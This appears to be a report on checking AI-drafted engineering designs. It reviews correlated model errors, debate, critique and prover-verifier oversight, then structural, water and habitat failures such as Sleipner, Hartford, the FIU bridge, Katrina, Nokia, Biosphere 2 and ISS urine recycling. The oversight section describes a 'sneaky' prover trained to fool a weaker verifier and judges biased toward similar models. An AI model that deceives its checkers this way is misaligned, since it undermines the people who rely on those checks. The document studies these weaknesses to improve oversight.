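In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

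Buying the checker from a different company therefore gives less protection than it appears to. This doesn't mean that better models are worse checkers. They make fewer mistakes overall, and the remaining ones are probably concentrated on hard or misleading questions.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues measured how similar two models are by how often they make the same mistakes, after allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy. Language-model judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for how good those models were. The researchers also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable.

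Both studies mainly used questions with fixed answers, and the models they tested are now old. Neither involved the design of a structure or a water system, so their percentages don't apply to the settlement. To measure the overlap, a client could give the designer and the proposed checker the same faulty designs and count the faults that both miss.

### Debate

Some researchers hope that a weak judge can supervise a stronger AI system if the system has to help the judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one such method, debate, in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, and each can point out flaws in the other's argument. A judge who knows less than either debater picks the winner. Training rewards the winner, so a debater should learn to expose false claims and avoid making claims its opponent can expose.

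Debate can greatly reduce the work of checking. Suppose two debaters disagree about the total weight of 1,024 roof members. One claims 9,000 kilonewtons, and the other knows the true figure is 10,000. The second debater asks the first to state the weight of each half of the list. The two figures have to add up to 9,000, so at least one is wrong. The second debater picks that half and asks the first to divide it again. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single member, and the judge can look up its weight instead of adding up the whole list.

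This works because the wrong total must contain a wrong part that the other debater can find. Engineering arguments are often less clear-cut. A debater may suspect that a long argument is wrong without being able to say where, and the judge may then side with the more confident speaker. Debate also doesn't help if a load is missing from the list and neither debater notices, which is a serious possibility when they are copies of the same model.

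In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters could read and quote from but the judges could not see. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For language-model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. These are large gains, but the judges' main disadvantage was lacking the text, and a debater could make up for that by quoting the right passage.

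In the same year, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming. Judges did better with debate than with a single AI adviser that might be arguing for the wrong answer. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results of this second comparison were mixed on the other tasks. Checking a roof is usually more like those other tasks, since the engineer has all the drawings and the difficulty is understanding them.

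In 2025, Engels and colleagues studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees grows. They gave models chess-style ratings and had weaker models oversee stronger ones in several games. With a gap of 400 points, at which the stronger chess player would be expected to score about 91%, the overseer succeeded about 52% of the time in debate but only about 10% of the time when it had to find a hidden flaw in a computer program. Finding hidden flaws in a design seems closer to the second task, although an engineer with a solver has help that these overseers lacked.

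### Critique and prover-verifier training

Critique is a simpler method, in which one model writes down what is wrong with a piece of work and a person decides whether to believe it. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer programs. People inserted subtle bugs into AI-written programs and recorded them, much as Stewart and Melchers planted errors in wind-load calculations. The model then wrote criticisms, people rated them, and the training rewarded the kinds that people rated highly.

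The trained critic caught more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic did alone, which is a good argument for using it to help human reviewers rather than to replace them.

Luo and colleagues cite studies in which language models that reviewed their own reasoning without outside feedback improved little, and sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues cite others in which revision helped mainly when the criticism came from running a tool. A critic of the settlement's drains should therefore be able to run the hydraulic model, so that any warning that a pipe will flood includes the storm and water level an engineer needs to reproduce the result.

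Prover-verifier training is meant to make the work itself easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tested it in 2024 on school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell whether they are correct. The prover is then trained to convince the verifier in two roles, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. The researchers retrain the verifier on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and repeat the process several times.

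Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions, although they had taken no part in the training. However, the prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer. This tradeoff might be acceptable for life-support infrastructure. For example, a client could accept a slightly heavier roof if engineers were much better able to check it.

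These experiments with debate, critique and prover-verifier training used stories, programs, mathematics and games, not engineering designs. The researchers knew the right answers and could use them to train the models or score the results. A solver could provide some of the right answers for a roof or a drain. For the recycling loop, the answers would have to include which unlisted contaminants build up over a year. A small verifier can't learn to recognise a safe treatment plan from examples that nobody has been able to label.

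There is little reason to hold a debate on questions that a solver can settle, such as how far a storey moves. These methods would be more useful for checking the assumptions that go into the solver. One model could propose the list of loads for the roof, and another could be rewarded for naming a credible load that is missing from it. An engineer can judge, without repeating any of the calculations, whether snow might slide from an upper part of the roof onto a lower one.

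## Investigations of structural failures

The researchers in those experiments usually knew which errors were there to find. When a real structure fails, investigators can work out which error got past its checkers, and sometimes why. In three of the four cases below, the designers made a mistake that somebody could have found with the knowledge of the time. In the fourth, the designers followed a building code that was wrong.

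### A wall that needed more steel

In August 1991, Norwegian Contractors was lowering the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform into a fjord to test it. The base had 24 cells, each 12 metres across, and four shafts. Water burst into one shaft, and within minutes the base sank in 230 metres of water. Everyone on board escaped. The base had cost 1.3 billion kroner, or $194 million, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *SUBSTRUCTURE SINKING MAY DELAY SLEIPNER GAS* (1991), and its owner, Statoil, had to look for gas from other fields to meet its contracts.

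Round cells leave a three-sided gap where they meet, and engineers call the concrete around that gap a tricell. Seawater filled the gap and pressed on the wall between the gap and the shaft. The wall had to resist shear, a force that makes one part of a material slide past another. The designers' finite element analysis underestimated the shear by 47%. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *FAILURE OF AN OFFSHORE PLATFORM* explains that, as a result, the wall that failed had no stirrups, the steel bars that tie concrete together against shear.

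As with Clough's plate, repeating the computer's calculation would not have exposed the error, but a rough hand calculation probably would have. At a depth of 65 metres, where the wall broke, the seawater pressure is about 650 kilonewtons per square metre. If the wall spans 4 metres between its supports, each end must carry half the load, or 650 × 4 / 2 = 1,300 kilonewtons per metre of height. An analysis that was 47% too low would give about 690. Choosing the span is partly a matter of judgement, because the wall joins other concrete at its ends, but that could hardly explain a nearly twofold difference.

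Ivar (1997) attributes the loss to two simultaneous errors, the inaccurate analysis and an unfortunate arrangement of the steel. According to Canadian Consulting Engineer, the tricell could have withstood about 20 more metres of water if the stirrups had continued higher up the wall, or if some other bars had been half a metre longer. Better detailing might therefore have let the platform pass its test without anyone ever discovering that the analysis was wrong.

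The cause of the Sleipner sinking is well established. Statoil investigated and blamed design errors and the failure of a tricell (Oil & Gas Journal, *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS*, 1991). Norwegian Contractors also investigated, then tested eight full-scale sections, which confirmed the explanation (Industriminne, *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen*, 2018). A more careful finite element analysis after the accident predicted failure at 62 metres, very close to the depth at which the structure actually failed.

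Ivar's recommendations include coordinating the preliminary design more closely with the detailed analysis and adding automatic warnings to commercial software. They imply that the designers had no reliable step for checking the computer's results against a rough early estimate. An AI agent that sizes steel directly from a solver's output would have the same weakness unless someone added that check.

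### A roof that sagged twice as far as predicted

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut was a space frame, with two horizontal grids of steel bars, one 6.4 metres above the other, joined by diagonal bars. It measured 91 by 110 metres, about half the width of the settlement's roof. At 4:19 in the morning on 18 January 1978, it fell 25 metres to the arena floor under heavy snow. Five thousand basketball fans had left a few hours earlier, and nobody was hurt.

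*Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) reviews the findings of Lev Zetlin Associates, which investigated the collapse for the city. The snow and the roof together weighed between 3.2 and 3.5 kilonewtons per square metre, about half of the 6.7 that the roof should have been able to carry. The bars of the upper grid were in compression, so they could buckle. The designers assumed that braces held these 9.14-metre bars at their midpoints, which would halve the length over which they could bow and, by the standard buckling formula, quadruple the load they could carry. But the bars along the edges had no effective brace at the midpoint, and most of the inner bars were braced in only one direction.

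The engineers had used a computer analysis to confirm that their unusual, money-saving design was safe. Their model left out the smaller bars that were supposed to brace the main ones. It also applied the roof's weight only at the main joints, although some of it rested on the middle of the bars and bent them. The worst-placed bars carried 852% more than their safe load.

An independent reviewer who built a new model from the drawings would probably have noticed the missing braces. Hartford usually required an outside review for projects this size but did not require one for the arena. The construction manager also refused to hire a structural engineer to inspect the work, calling it a waste of money.

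There were several warnings about the roof during construction. Before workers installed the deck, surveyors found that the frame's sag was twice the computed value. The engineers replied that such differences were to be expected. The frame was about 28% heavier than they had estimated, but that would have increased the sag by only about the same percentage, so something else had to be wrong. A subcontractor then found that the outside panels did not fit the distorted frame. The project manager told him to deal with it or take responsibility for the delay, so he altered the supports.

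The design failed a validation test when the sag was measured, but the engineers kept the model and dismissed the measurement. Some of the language models that Yang and Wang tested similarly ignored the gauge on a beam. Before construction in the settlement begins, someone other than the designer should decide how large a difference between the predicted and measured values will stop the work.

Investigators did not fully agree on the cause of the Hartford collapse. A second firm, Loomis and Loomis, also blamed gross design errors but thought the bars had twisted before they bowed. A consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a faulty weld at the scoreboard, an explanation no other investigator accepted. The design engineers disputed the Zetlin findings. The parties settled out of court after six years, so no judge ruled on the evidence.

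### A review that left out the joints

On 15 March 2018 a footbridge under construction at Florida International University in Miami fell onto a busy road, killing one worker and five people in vehicles and injuring ten others. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), gives an unusually full account of the design and its review.

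The 53-metre span was a concrete truss with a single row of sloping members between the deck and a canopy. At the north end, member 11 met the deck at an angle of about 32 degrees and pushed outward along it. Friction and steel bars across the joint had to keep the member from sliding off the end of the deck.

The design firm, FIGG, underestimated the force pushing on a joint in the bridge, using a figure below 4,450 kilonewtons. After the collapse, four federal engineers each modelled the bridge with different software and got between about 8,000 and 8,200 kilonewtons. One of FIGG's own several models, for the finished bridge, had given about 8,900 for the same joint. The NTSB could not determine why the firm ignored that result.

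FIGG also overestimated the joint's strength by about 20%, because it multiplied the bridge's weight by 1.25. Engineers normally use a factor like this to be cautious, but at this joint the weight also pressed the surfaces together and increased the friction, so the cautious factor was 0.9. Together, the two errors meant that the joint was about 2.2 times as heavily loaded, relative to its strength, as FIGG believed. The joint had little more than a quarter of the steel it needed.

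Florida required a separate firm to verify the design with different software. FIGG first planned to have another of its own offices do the review, but the state objected and FIGG had to find an outside firm. Louis Berger offered to do the work for $110,000 in ten weeks. After FIGG received lower bids, Louis Berger agreed to do the same work for $61,000 in seven weeks.

The reviewer used different software, but he modelled only the finished bridge and checked its members, not the joints between them or the stages of construction. He told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints but that there was not enough money or time. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had removed this work from the contract, and his firm, Louis Berger, certified that the plans met all the requirements. The state had never approved the firm to review complex concrete bridges, although the state's website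 mistakenly listed it as approved.

The check failed because nobody looked at the joint, not because the reviewer made the designers' mistake. He already had the force in member 11, and at 32 degrees about 85% of that force acts along the deck, so he could easily have estimated the push. An independent program and engineer are little use if they leave out the part that fails. The settlement should ask every checker, human or AI, to list the joints and construction stages they covered, and treat anything not listed as unchecked.

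Even the corrected calculation did not fully predict the failure. It showed a worse overload at the south end of the bridge, but the joint there held because it had thicker concrete behind it. The north joint failed because it had thinner concrete behind it and hollow pipes running through it, which weakened the concrete.

### Nineteen days of cracking

The first crack at the north joint appeared on 24 February, when workers removed the temporary supports and the bridge had to carry its own weight. The cracks grew much worse on 10 March, after a crew moved the span into place and loosened the steel rods inside member 11. They became more than 40 times as wide as the 0.4-millimetre limit that engineers often accept for cracks in reinforced concrete. The university, the builder, the inspectors and FIGG knew about the cracks, but FIGG's engineer repeatedly said that they were not a safety concern.

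On 15 March FIGG had the rods tightened again, probably to clamp the joint together. Because the member sloped, each kilonewton of clamping force also added 1.6 kilonewtons of push along the deck. FIGG's calculations assumed that each kilonewton of clamping added one kilonewton of friction, so by its own figures the repair increased the push more than the resistance to it. The bridge fell just after the crew retightened the rods.

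No independent engineer reviewed the repair, which FIGG did not consider a design change, though the NTSB did. The road under the bridge also stayed open, which is why most of the dead were in vehicles, and closing it would not have required anyone to understand what caused the cracks.

An ASCE committee later commented on the recommendations in ASCE's *Florida International University Pedestrian Bridge Collapse*, but it did not investigate the failure independently. The close agreement among the four federal models better supports NTSB's account of the loads.

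An AI agent asked to explain cracks like these could easily defend its own design. Its explanation should not be enough reason to leave people under the structure. A fixed limit on crack width, with an order to clear the area when a crack exceeds it, would protect them while engineers look for the cause.

### When the building code was wrong

Before 1994, many engineers thought welded steel moment frames were almost invulnerable to earthquakes. In these frames, welds join the beams rigidly to the columns. In a strong earthquake, the ends of the beams are supposed to yield and absorb energy without breaking. The lower-bound theorem depends on the same ductile behaviour.

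On 17 January 1994 an earthquake struck Northridge, in Los Angeles. Workers at the unfinished Getty museum noticed cracks in the steel connections. At Santa Clarita City Hall, an engineer opened a ceiling and a broken bolt fell on his head. Hamburger's *Welded Steel Moment Resisting Frames* reports that engineers eventually found visible fractures in more than 20 buildings. In a few of these, more than half the connections were damaged. Ultrasonic tests found possible cracks in well over 100 buildings. Some connections had broken before the steel around them yielded.

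The fractures caused no deaths or collapses, according to Malley, Carter and Saunders (2000), in *Seismic Design Guidelines and Provisions for Steel-Framed Buildings*. But finding them was expensive, because many damaged buildings looked sound from outside and inspectors had to strip away finishes and fireproofing. Repairs cost even more, and for at least one building demolition was more practical. The research programme that followed cost $12 million.

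Ordinary design checks could not have caught the problem because the whole profession shared the error. The 1988 building code required this type of connection unless an engineer proved that another would work, and engineers had to design any alternative for forces 25% higher. A conscientious checker would therefore have approved the dangerous connection and questioned a designer who tried to avoid it.

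A later report from NEHRP, the US government's earthquake-safety programme, explains what the profession had overlooked. Much of the early testing used small beams and columns. To save labour, builders later made fewer rigid connections and used larger members for them, which put more strain on each weld. Much of the steel was also stronger than its specification, so it could put more force on the weld before yielding, and the common welding materials were brittle. The welder often sat on top of the beam and had to stop and restart each pass at its centre. A steel strip left under the finished weld hid any defects from inspectors. Some researchers had noticed signs of brittle failure in their tests, but the profession paid too little attention to their concerns.

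The connection's good record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Steel-framed buildings had done well in the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, but those frames had riveted joints and masonry walls that provided most of the resistance to sideways forces. The newer frames survived several earthquakes between 1971 and 1989, but the shaking was moderate in the city centres where many of them stood, and inspections were cursory. Engineers found a few fractures but did not understand their importance or publicize them.

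Full-size tests of the connections actually in use could have revealed the weakness. After Northridge, an emergency code change removed the standard connection and required engineers to show by testing that their connections worked. The research programme included more than 120 full-scale tests.

A language model trained on the engineering literature of 1993 would probably have recommended the faulty connection, and a second model checking it against the code would have approved it. A formal proof of compliance would have been correct but would not have revealed the fault. The settlement should have someone load full-size roof joints until they break, using the same steel and welds as the real structure and testing at the same low temperatures. This is especially important if the AI's design uses an accepted joint at a size that nobody has tested.

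### Sorting failures by cause

These four cases give little evidence of how common each kind of mistake is. In 1976 Matousek and Schneider published a study of 800 failures drawn from insurers' files and concluded that effective control could have prevented many of them. Engineers usually quote them as estimating that the next person in the process could have caught about a third of the errors with ordinary care, and that additional checks could have caught roughly half.

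In a more recent set of Irish cases, contractors' errors caused about 60% of the failures and designers' errors about 40%, but designers' errors caused all three of the potentially most serious failures. Contemporary structural theory could explain every case, which suggests that most failures come from not applying existing knowledge. If so, an AI system that reliably applied what engineers already know could prevent many failures, provided it did not introduce others.

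Estimates of what checking could have prevented are probably too high. An investigator knows that something failed and roughly where to look, while a checker has to search the whole design with no reason to suspect one joint more than another. The Florida bridge had an additional check, and it missed the error. The estimates also depend on the type of check. Rebuilding the analysis in a second program would probably have exposed the Sleipner error. It would have helped at Hartford only if the second engineer had entered the real braces. It would not have helped with the Northridge connections, because both analyses would have used the same assumption about how the welds behaved.

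Records of structural failures also leave out the errors that somebody caught. Suppose 1,000 designs each contain a serious error, checkers catch 950 of the errors, and the other 50 structures fail. Investigators would see only the 50 failures, even though checkers caught 95% of the errors. Only experiments with planted errors, or complete records from design offices, can show how often checking succeeds.

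Insurers record the failures that people claim for, which are not a fair sample of all failures. The files also omit structures with errors that have not yet met a severe enough load. The Northridge earthquake cracked connections in buildings up to 30 years old, and until then those buildings would have counted as successes.

### Has AI-drafted design caused a failure?

None of these cases involved present-day AI. A search in late 2026 found no published investigation that traced a structural failure or near miss to a design drafted by an AI system.

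A lack of reported failures is weak evidence that AI-drafted designs are safe. Nobody publishes a count of the structures that contractors have built from them, and the number is probably still small. By the rule of three, even 300 such structures without a failure would show only that fewer than about 1% fail over the period observed. That period has been short, and a flawed structure can stand for years, as Hartford's roof did for five years with bars that had been overloaded from the start.

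Near misses are even less likely to become public. An engineer who notices that an agent has left out a load will normally correct the model and move on. An investigator may also not learn that AI drafted part of a design, because the drawings carry an engineer's name and the calculations come from an ordinary solver.

Owners can make future investigations easier by keeping the agent's inputs, its scripts, the results of every solver run and the version of the model. The NTSB could see that FIGG had a better estimate of the load on the joint, but not why the firm had rejected it. A complete log would show which results an agent had and which it used, though it might not reveal the real reason for the choice.

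## Investigations of failures in drainage, water recycling and closed habitats

The four systems below failed because soil, pipes, concrete or urine behaved in ways the designers had not allowed for. The calculations could all have been correct in each case, so a rough hand calculation, which would probably have exposed the error at Sleipner, would not have prevented these failures.

### A gap beside the floodwall

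Parts of New Orleans lie below sea level, so pumps lift the city's rainwater into canals that run to Lake Pontchartrain. In a hurricane the lake rises and pushes water back up the canals. To keep this water out of the city, the US Army Corps of Engineers had topped the canals' earth banks with I-walls, which are steel sheets driven into the bank with a concrete wall above them. On 29 August 2005, during Hurricane Katrina, I-walls on the 17th Street and London Avenue canals gave way, although the water was still below their tops.

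The Corps' investigators attributed all the I-wall breaches to the same mechanism, according to *Army Corps Admits Design Flaws in New Orleans Levees* in the Los Angeles Times. Rising water tilted the wall away from the canal and opened a small gap along the wall's base. Water ran into the gap and cut the bank in half, so only the half on the land side still resisted the water's pressure.

The gap matters because it lets water press on the buried part of the wall. Still water pushes on each metre of wall with a force, in kilonewtons, of about 4.9 times the square of its depth in metres. If the water stands 2 metres above the top of the bank and the steel goes 5 metres into it, the force without a gap is about 20 kilonewtons, acting on the top 2 metres of wall. If a gap reaches the bottom of the steel, the water presses on all 7 metres with a force of about 240 kilonewtons. The true increase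 is less than twelvefold because the soil was already pressing on the buried part, but the bank has also lost half its width.

At 17th Street, a weak layer of clay under the bank then gave way, and the bank slid sideways with the wall on it. At London Avenue, the gap let water into the sand below, and two breaches opened, one 125 metres wide. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Sees Design Issue in Failures of Levees* reports that these failures flooded much of the central city. *Stability of I-Walls in New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina*, a paper from the investigation, describes the gap as a hydraulic short circuit. It gave the water an easy path under the bank, which made erosion more likely, and it raised the upward pressure on the soil behind the wall.

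About 80% of the city flooded. The storm and flood killed roughly a thousand people in Louisiana, but the canal breaches caused only some of those deaths, because water also poured over and through other levees.

This was a design error. A stability calculation for an undivided bank can be accurate and still be useless once the bank has split, and a second engineer with different software would have got the same reassuring answer. People disagree about whether the Corps should have known better. Its own report said that it had failed to recognise the potential for this failure, while outside experts, including a team from the University of California, Berkeley, accused it of ignoring evidence it already had. *Levee Exhibition with Photos* claims that the Corps misread a field test it had run near Morgan City, Louisiana, in the 1980s and so, to save $100 million, drove the steel at 17th Street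 no deeper than 17 feet (5 metres) instead of 31 to 46 feet. Campaigners produced the exhibition, so its figures need independent support.

After the water went down, investigators found gaps behind I-walls in many places, including places where the wall had held. The paper on I-wall stability therefore recommends that designers always assume a gap. This rule is good because designers don't have to predict whether a gap will open at a particular wall. The Corps rebuilt the broken sections with stronger walls on wide bases and deep piles, and put gates and pumps at the mouths of the canals to keep the lake out.

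### A valve between sewage and drinking water

The sewage works in Nokia, a Finnish town of 30,000 people, used treated sewage, or effluent, for jobs that did not need clean water. A valve connected the effluent pipe to the town's drinking-water pipe. On 28 November 2007 someone opened the valve during maintenance and left it open for two days. The effluent was at higher pressure than the drinking water, so about 450 cubic metres of it flowed into the town's supply.

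Laine, Huovinen and colleagues (2010), in *An extensive gastroenteritis outbreak after drinking-water contamination by sewage effluent, Finland*, measured the harm unusually well by sending questionnaires to random samples of people in the contaminated part of Nokia, the rest of the town and another municipality 35 kilometres away. Over the eight weeks covered, 53% of people in the contaminated area had diarrhoea or vomiting, compared with 15.6% in the rest of Nokia and 6.5% in the other municipality. The researchers estimate that 8,453 residents fell ill, about 6,500 more than would have anyway. Only 1,222 visits to the health centre had been recorded by the end of the year, so a count of patients would have missed most of the outbreak.

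Laine and colleagues know of no deaths that the outbreak caused directly. In *Nokian vesikriisi yllätti*, a study of how the town handled the crisis, Lavento (2009) says the outbreak possibly caused two.

Nokia used about 4,250 cubic metres of water a day, so the 450 cubic metres of effluent was around 5% of two days' supply. A 5% drop in the clean water leaving the waterworks could easily pass for ordinary variation, and an engineer who checked the town's water balance might have seen nothing odd. But the effluent went mainly to the southern districts, home to just under a third of the population. If those districts used a third of the water, about a sixth of what came out of their taps was effluent. Lavento writes that at first a coffee cup of it could make someone ill.

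Residents noticed the problem long before officials understood it. According to Lavento, the effluent began to flow at about noon on Wednesday, and the first complaints reached the waterworks at 15:30. The town had dozens of pipe breaks and bouts of discoloured water every year, so the staff assumed the maintenance had shaken harmless deposits loose, and they flushed the pipes until midnight. More complaints came in on Thursday, some to the health centre, the health inspector and the local newspaper's website. At 06:50 on Friday people began to report stomach illness. At 11:30 the health inspector ordered a boil-water notice, which the town published on its website at 12:47. The notice mentioned impurities but did not say that anyone was ill.

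The inspector's order came 44 hours after the first complaint. If the effluent flowed at a steady rate, only about 33 of the 450 cubic metres had entered the network before that complaint. Someone who responded that evening by testing the water and closing the valve could have kept most of the effluent out.

Officials found the open valve on Friday, but removing the contamination took much longer. They lifted the boil-water notice in the clean part of town after 12 days. In the contaminated part, samples kept testing positive for viruses despite chlorination and flushing, and the last restrictions ended on 18 February 2008, 80 days after they began.

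Both design and operation were at fault. Someone left the valve open, but a design should never allow one open valve to let sewage into a town's tap water. Designers can prevent this with an air gap, in which the clean pipe ends above the tank it fills, so nothing can flow back into it. Laine and colleagues report that someone had built the connection decades earlier, when the rules did not forbid it, and that investigators never established its purpose. A design agent asked to extend such a network would work from drawings and a hydraulic model. If both omitted the valve, the agent could produce a design that was correct for the network in those records but not for the real one.

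Finland's health ministry then asked every municipality to look for similar faults and published the results in *Sammanfogningarna i fastigheters vattenapparatur bristfälliga*. Inspectors visited about 4,750 sites and found faulty connections at 38% of them (about 1,800), though only a few could have harmed the drinking water, and then only in exceptional circumstances. The inspectors concentrated on risky places such as sewage works, power stations and factories, so the national share is presumably lower. The authorities ordered repairs, and the ministry announced plans to make waterworks prepare for emergencies and assess their risks.

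### Oxygen that disappeared into concrete

Biosphere 2 is a glass and steel building of about 1.3 hectares in Arizona, where eight people tried to live for two years on the food, air and water they could produce and recycle inside. When they sealed themselves in on 26 September 1991, the air held 20.9% oxygen, the same as outdoors. Sixteen months later it held about 14.5%, which gives a person about as much oxygen as air at an altitude of 4,000 metres. Some of the crew were exhausted and slept badly.

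The soil was using up the oxygen. The designers had given the crops and forests soil rich in organic matter, and microbes take in oxygen and give off carbon dioxide as they break it down. Plants do the reverse, and extra carbon dioxide normally makes them grow faster and release more oxygen, so a temporary imbalance should correct itself.

Microbes produce roughly one molecule of carbon dioxide for each molecule of oxygen they use, so the loss of 6.4 percentage points of oxygen should have left about 6% carbon dioxide in the air or fed a great deal of extra plant growth. The air never held more than a fraction of 1%, and the plants had not grown nearly enough to account for the difference. For a while nobody could explain what else was removing the carbon dioxide.

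Severinghaus, Broecker and colleagues traced it to the building itself in *Oxygen loss in Biosphere 2* (1994). Concrete contains calcium hydroxide, which reacts with carbon dioxide to form calcium carbonate and water:

Ca(OH)₂ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + H₂O.

The carbonate locks up the carbon along with the oxygen that the microbes had taken from the air. Concrete samples from inside the building contained far more carbonate than samples from outdoors, and the mix of carbon isotopes (carbon atoms with different weights) supported the explanation. The concrete had also protected the crew, since air with 6% carbon dioxide would soon have made them seriously ill, but it hid the imbalance and kept the plants from correcting it.

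This was a design error, and no operator did anything wrong. The designers had treated concrete only as structure, when it was also part of the air system. After a few months, a mass balance for oxygen and carbon would have shown that something was missing, but not where the missing carbon had gone. Engineers have long known that concrete absorbs carbon dioxide, so an AI system would have had the necessary chemistry, but it would still have had to consider the walls when designing the air system.

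Managers began pumping in oxygen in January 1993, and workers sealed the concrete before a second crew moved in in 1994. That crew did not need extra oxygen, but stayed for only about six months. Even if oxygen had kept falling at the first crew's average rate of 0.4 percentage points a month, it would still have been at 18.5% when the second crew left, so their stay was too short to prove that the repair worked.

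### Urine that was different in orbit

The International Space Station recycles its crew's urine by distillation. The toilet adds an acid to the urine to stop microbes from growing and ammonia from escaping. The urine processor then boils off the water at low pressure in a spinning drum, collects the vapour and leaves behind brine. NASA designed the machine to recover 85% of the water and delivered it in November 2008.

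The salts stay in the brine, so recovering a fraction R of the water makes them 1/(1 − R) times as concentrated.

| Water recovered | Salts in the brine, compared with the urine | Water lost from 9 kg of urine and flush water a day |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.3 times | 2.7 kg |
| 75% | 4 times | 2.3 kg |
| 85% | 6.7 times | 1.4 kg |
| 90% | 10 times | 0.9 kg |

In weightlessness the body breaks down bone faster than it rebuilds it, and the calcium leaves in the urine. The station crew's urine therefore contained more calcium than the urine NASA had used in its tests, which came from people on Earth. The sulphuric acid added to the urine supplied sulphate. When the brine became concentrated enough, the calcium and sulphate formed solid calcium sulphate, the main ingredient of plaster. In late 2009 deposits disabled the distillation unit. Engineers found them when they examined the unit back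 on Earth.

Nobody was hurt. The station had stored water, a separate supply recovered from moisture in the cabin air, and deliveries from Earth. A space shuttle brought a replacement unit in February 2010.

NASA first lowered the processor's water recovery to about 70% and later allowed about 75%. Going from 85% to 70% halves the brine's concentration but doubles the water loss, an increase of almost 500 kilograms a year by the figures in the table. Engineers later replaced the sulphuric acid with phosphoric acid, which does not form calcium sulphate, so the processor could go back to 85%.

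The original mistake was in the design, because 85% was a safe setting only for the urine used in the tests. How the crew ran the machine also mattered, since the same hardware worked at a lower setting. NASA had tested the processor with real urine, which is a much better check than a calculation, but the donors were not losing bone as astronauts do in orbit. An engineer validating the settlement's loop could repeat this mistake by testing it with waste water from a town whose people eat, wash and take medicines differently.

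### How one fault reaches other systems

Biosphere 2 and the space station each had a fault in one system and enough time to deal with it. In a smaller habitat, a fault in one system can quickly disable others. Suppose a small meteorite blows away part of the soil that insulates a base on the Moon during the two-week lunar night. The rooms get colder, and the heaters draw more power. If the batteries cannot supply it, someone has to turn off other equipment, perhaps the fans that push air through the carbon dioxide filter. Water pipes near the damaged wall may freeze and burst. The damage to the insulation has then affected power, air and water within a day or so, and an engineer who inspected only the filter would find nothing wrong with it.

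*HabSim* (Vaccino, Lund and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that researchers at Purdue University and elsewhere use to study such chains. The simulator connects models of a habitat's systems and follows a fault from its start, through the damage it causes elsewhere, until sensors detect it and someone repairs it. The paper's example is a fire in a lunar habitat. The simulator can also run the same emergency many times with random variations to show how often a design would cope.

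The main difficulty is choosing a model. Models based on physical laws give values for temperature and pressure but take a lot of computing. Simpler models only record which faults cause which others, so they run faster, but two experts may list different causes. Vaccino and colleagues combine the two approaches. Of 20 earlier models they classify, only four cover the spread, detection, diagnosis and repair of faults, and only one of those is based on physics.

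A simulator like this would be a useful check on an AI-designed habitat because it tests all the systems together. But someone has to decide how the simulator connects them. A simulation of Biosphere 2 with no link between the concrete and the air would have predicted plenty of oxygen.

Faults also have to be noticed, and the impact that leaves the hole in the insulation sets off no obvious alarm because the indoor temperature changes slowly. *Bayesian thermal digital twin for a space habitat* (Manikkan, Rhee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a digital twin, a computer model that is continually updated with measurements from the real system. The model uses temperature readings to estimate where and when the impact happened, how much insulation is gone and how long the crew has before the temperature becomes critical. It gives a probability for each estimate, so the crew can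 tell how certain it is.

The test used a laboratory habitat with a real interior, panels and sensors. The protective soil was simulated by a computer, which controlled how cold the equipment made the panels. The researchers also switched off the heating control, which made the damage easier to see. In a working habitat, the heaters would hide the first signs by keeping the rooms warm. The results show that the method can work, but the test was easier than a real impact would be.

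### Buffers and spares

A buffer is a reserve, such as a water tank, a battery or the air in the room, that keeps people alive while a system is down. The time it provides equals the amount in reserve divided by the rate of use.

Four people in a sealed habitat of 400 cubic metres breathe out about 4 kilograms of carbon dioxide a day. Each day this raises the carbon dioxide in the air by roughly 0.54 percentage points, and the crew's breathing lowers the oxygen by about 0.63 points. If every air system stops, carbon dioxide rises from 0.3% to 2% in about three days, while oxygen takes about eight days to fall from 21% to 16%. Carbon dioxide would therefore endanger the crew long before they ran short of oxygen. Biosphere 2 had so much air and so many plants that a similar change took more than a year.

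The shortest buffer limits how long the crew has to respond to a failure. Three days of breathable air are little help if the batteries that heat the rooms last twelve hours. Even with the full three days, a crew that takes two days to notice that the filter has stopped and half a day to find out why has only half a day left to fix it. A cheap sensor that raises the alarm two days earlier may be worth more than the extra air in a much bigger room.

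Spare parts extend the time further if the designers have estimated the failure rate correctly. Suppose a pump is expected to fail once every two years, and a three-year mission carries three spares. If failures are random, the chance of a fourth failure, which would leave no working pump, is about 7%. If the pump really fails once a year because the water contains more calcium than anyone expected, the chance is 35%. Spares help even less when the fault is certain to recur. A second distillation unit on the space station, run at 85% with the same acid, would eventually have clogged like the first.

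### Warning time, reserves and escape

The four failures gave people very different chances of rescue.

| Failure | Warning | Reserves | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | Days for the hurricane, almost none for the walls | None once the water was in the house | By road beforehand; to roofs and boats afterwards |
| Nokia | Bad taste and smell within hours, boil-water notice after two days | Boiled water and deliveries from outside | Not needed |
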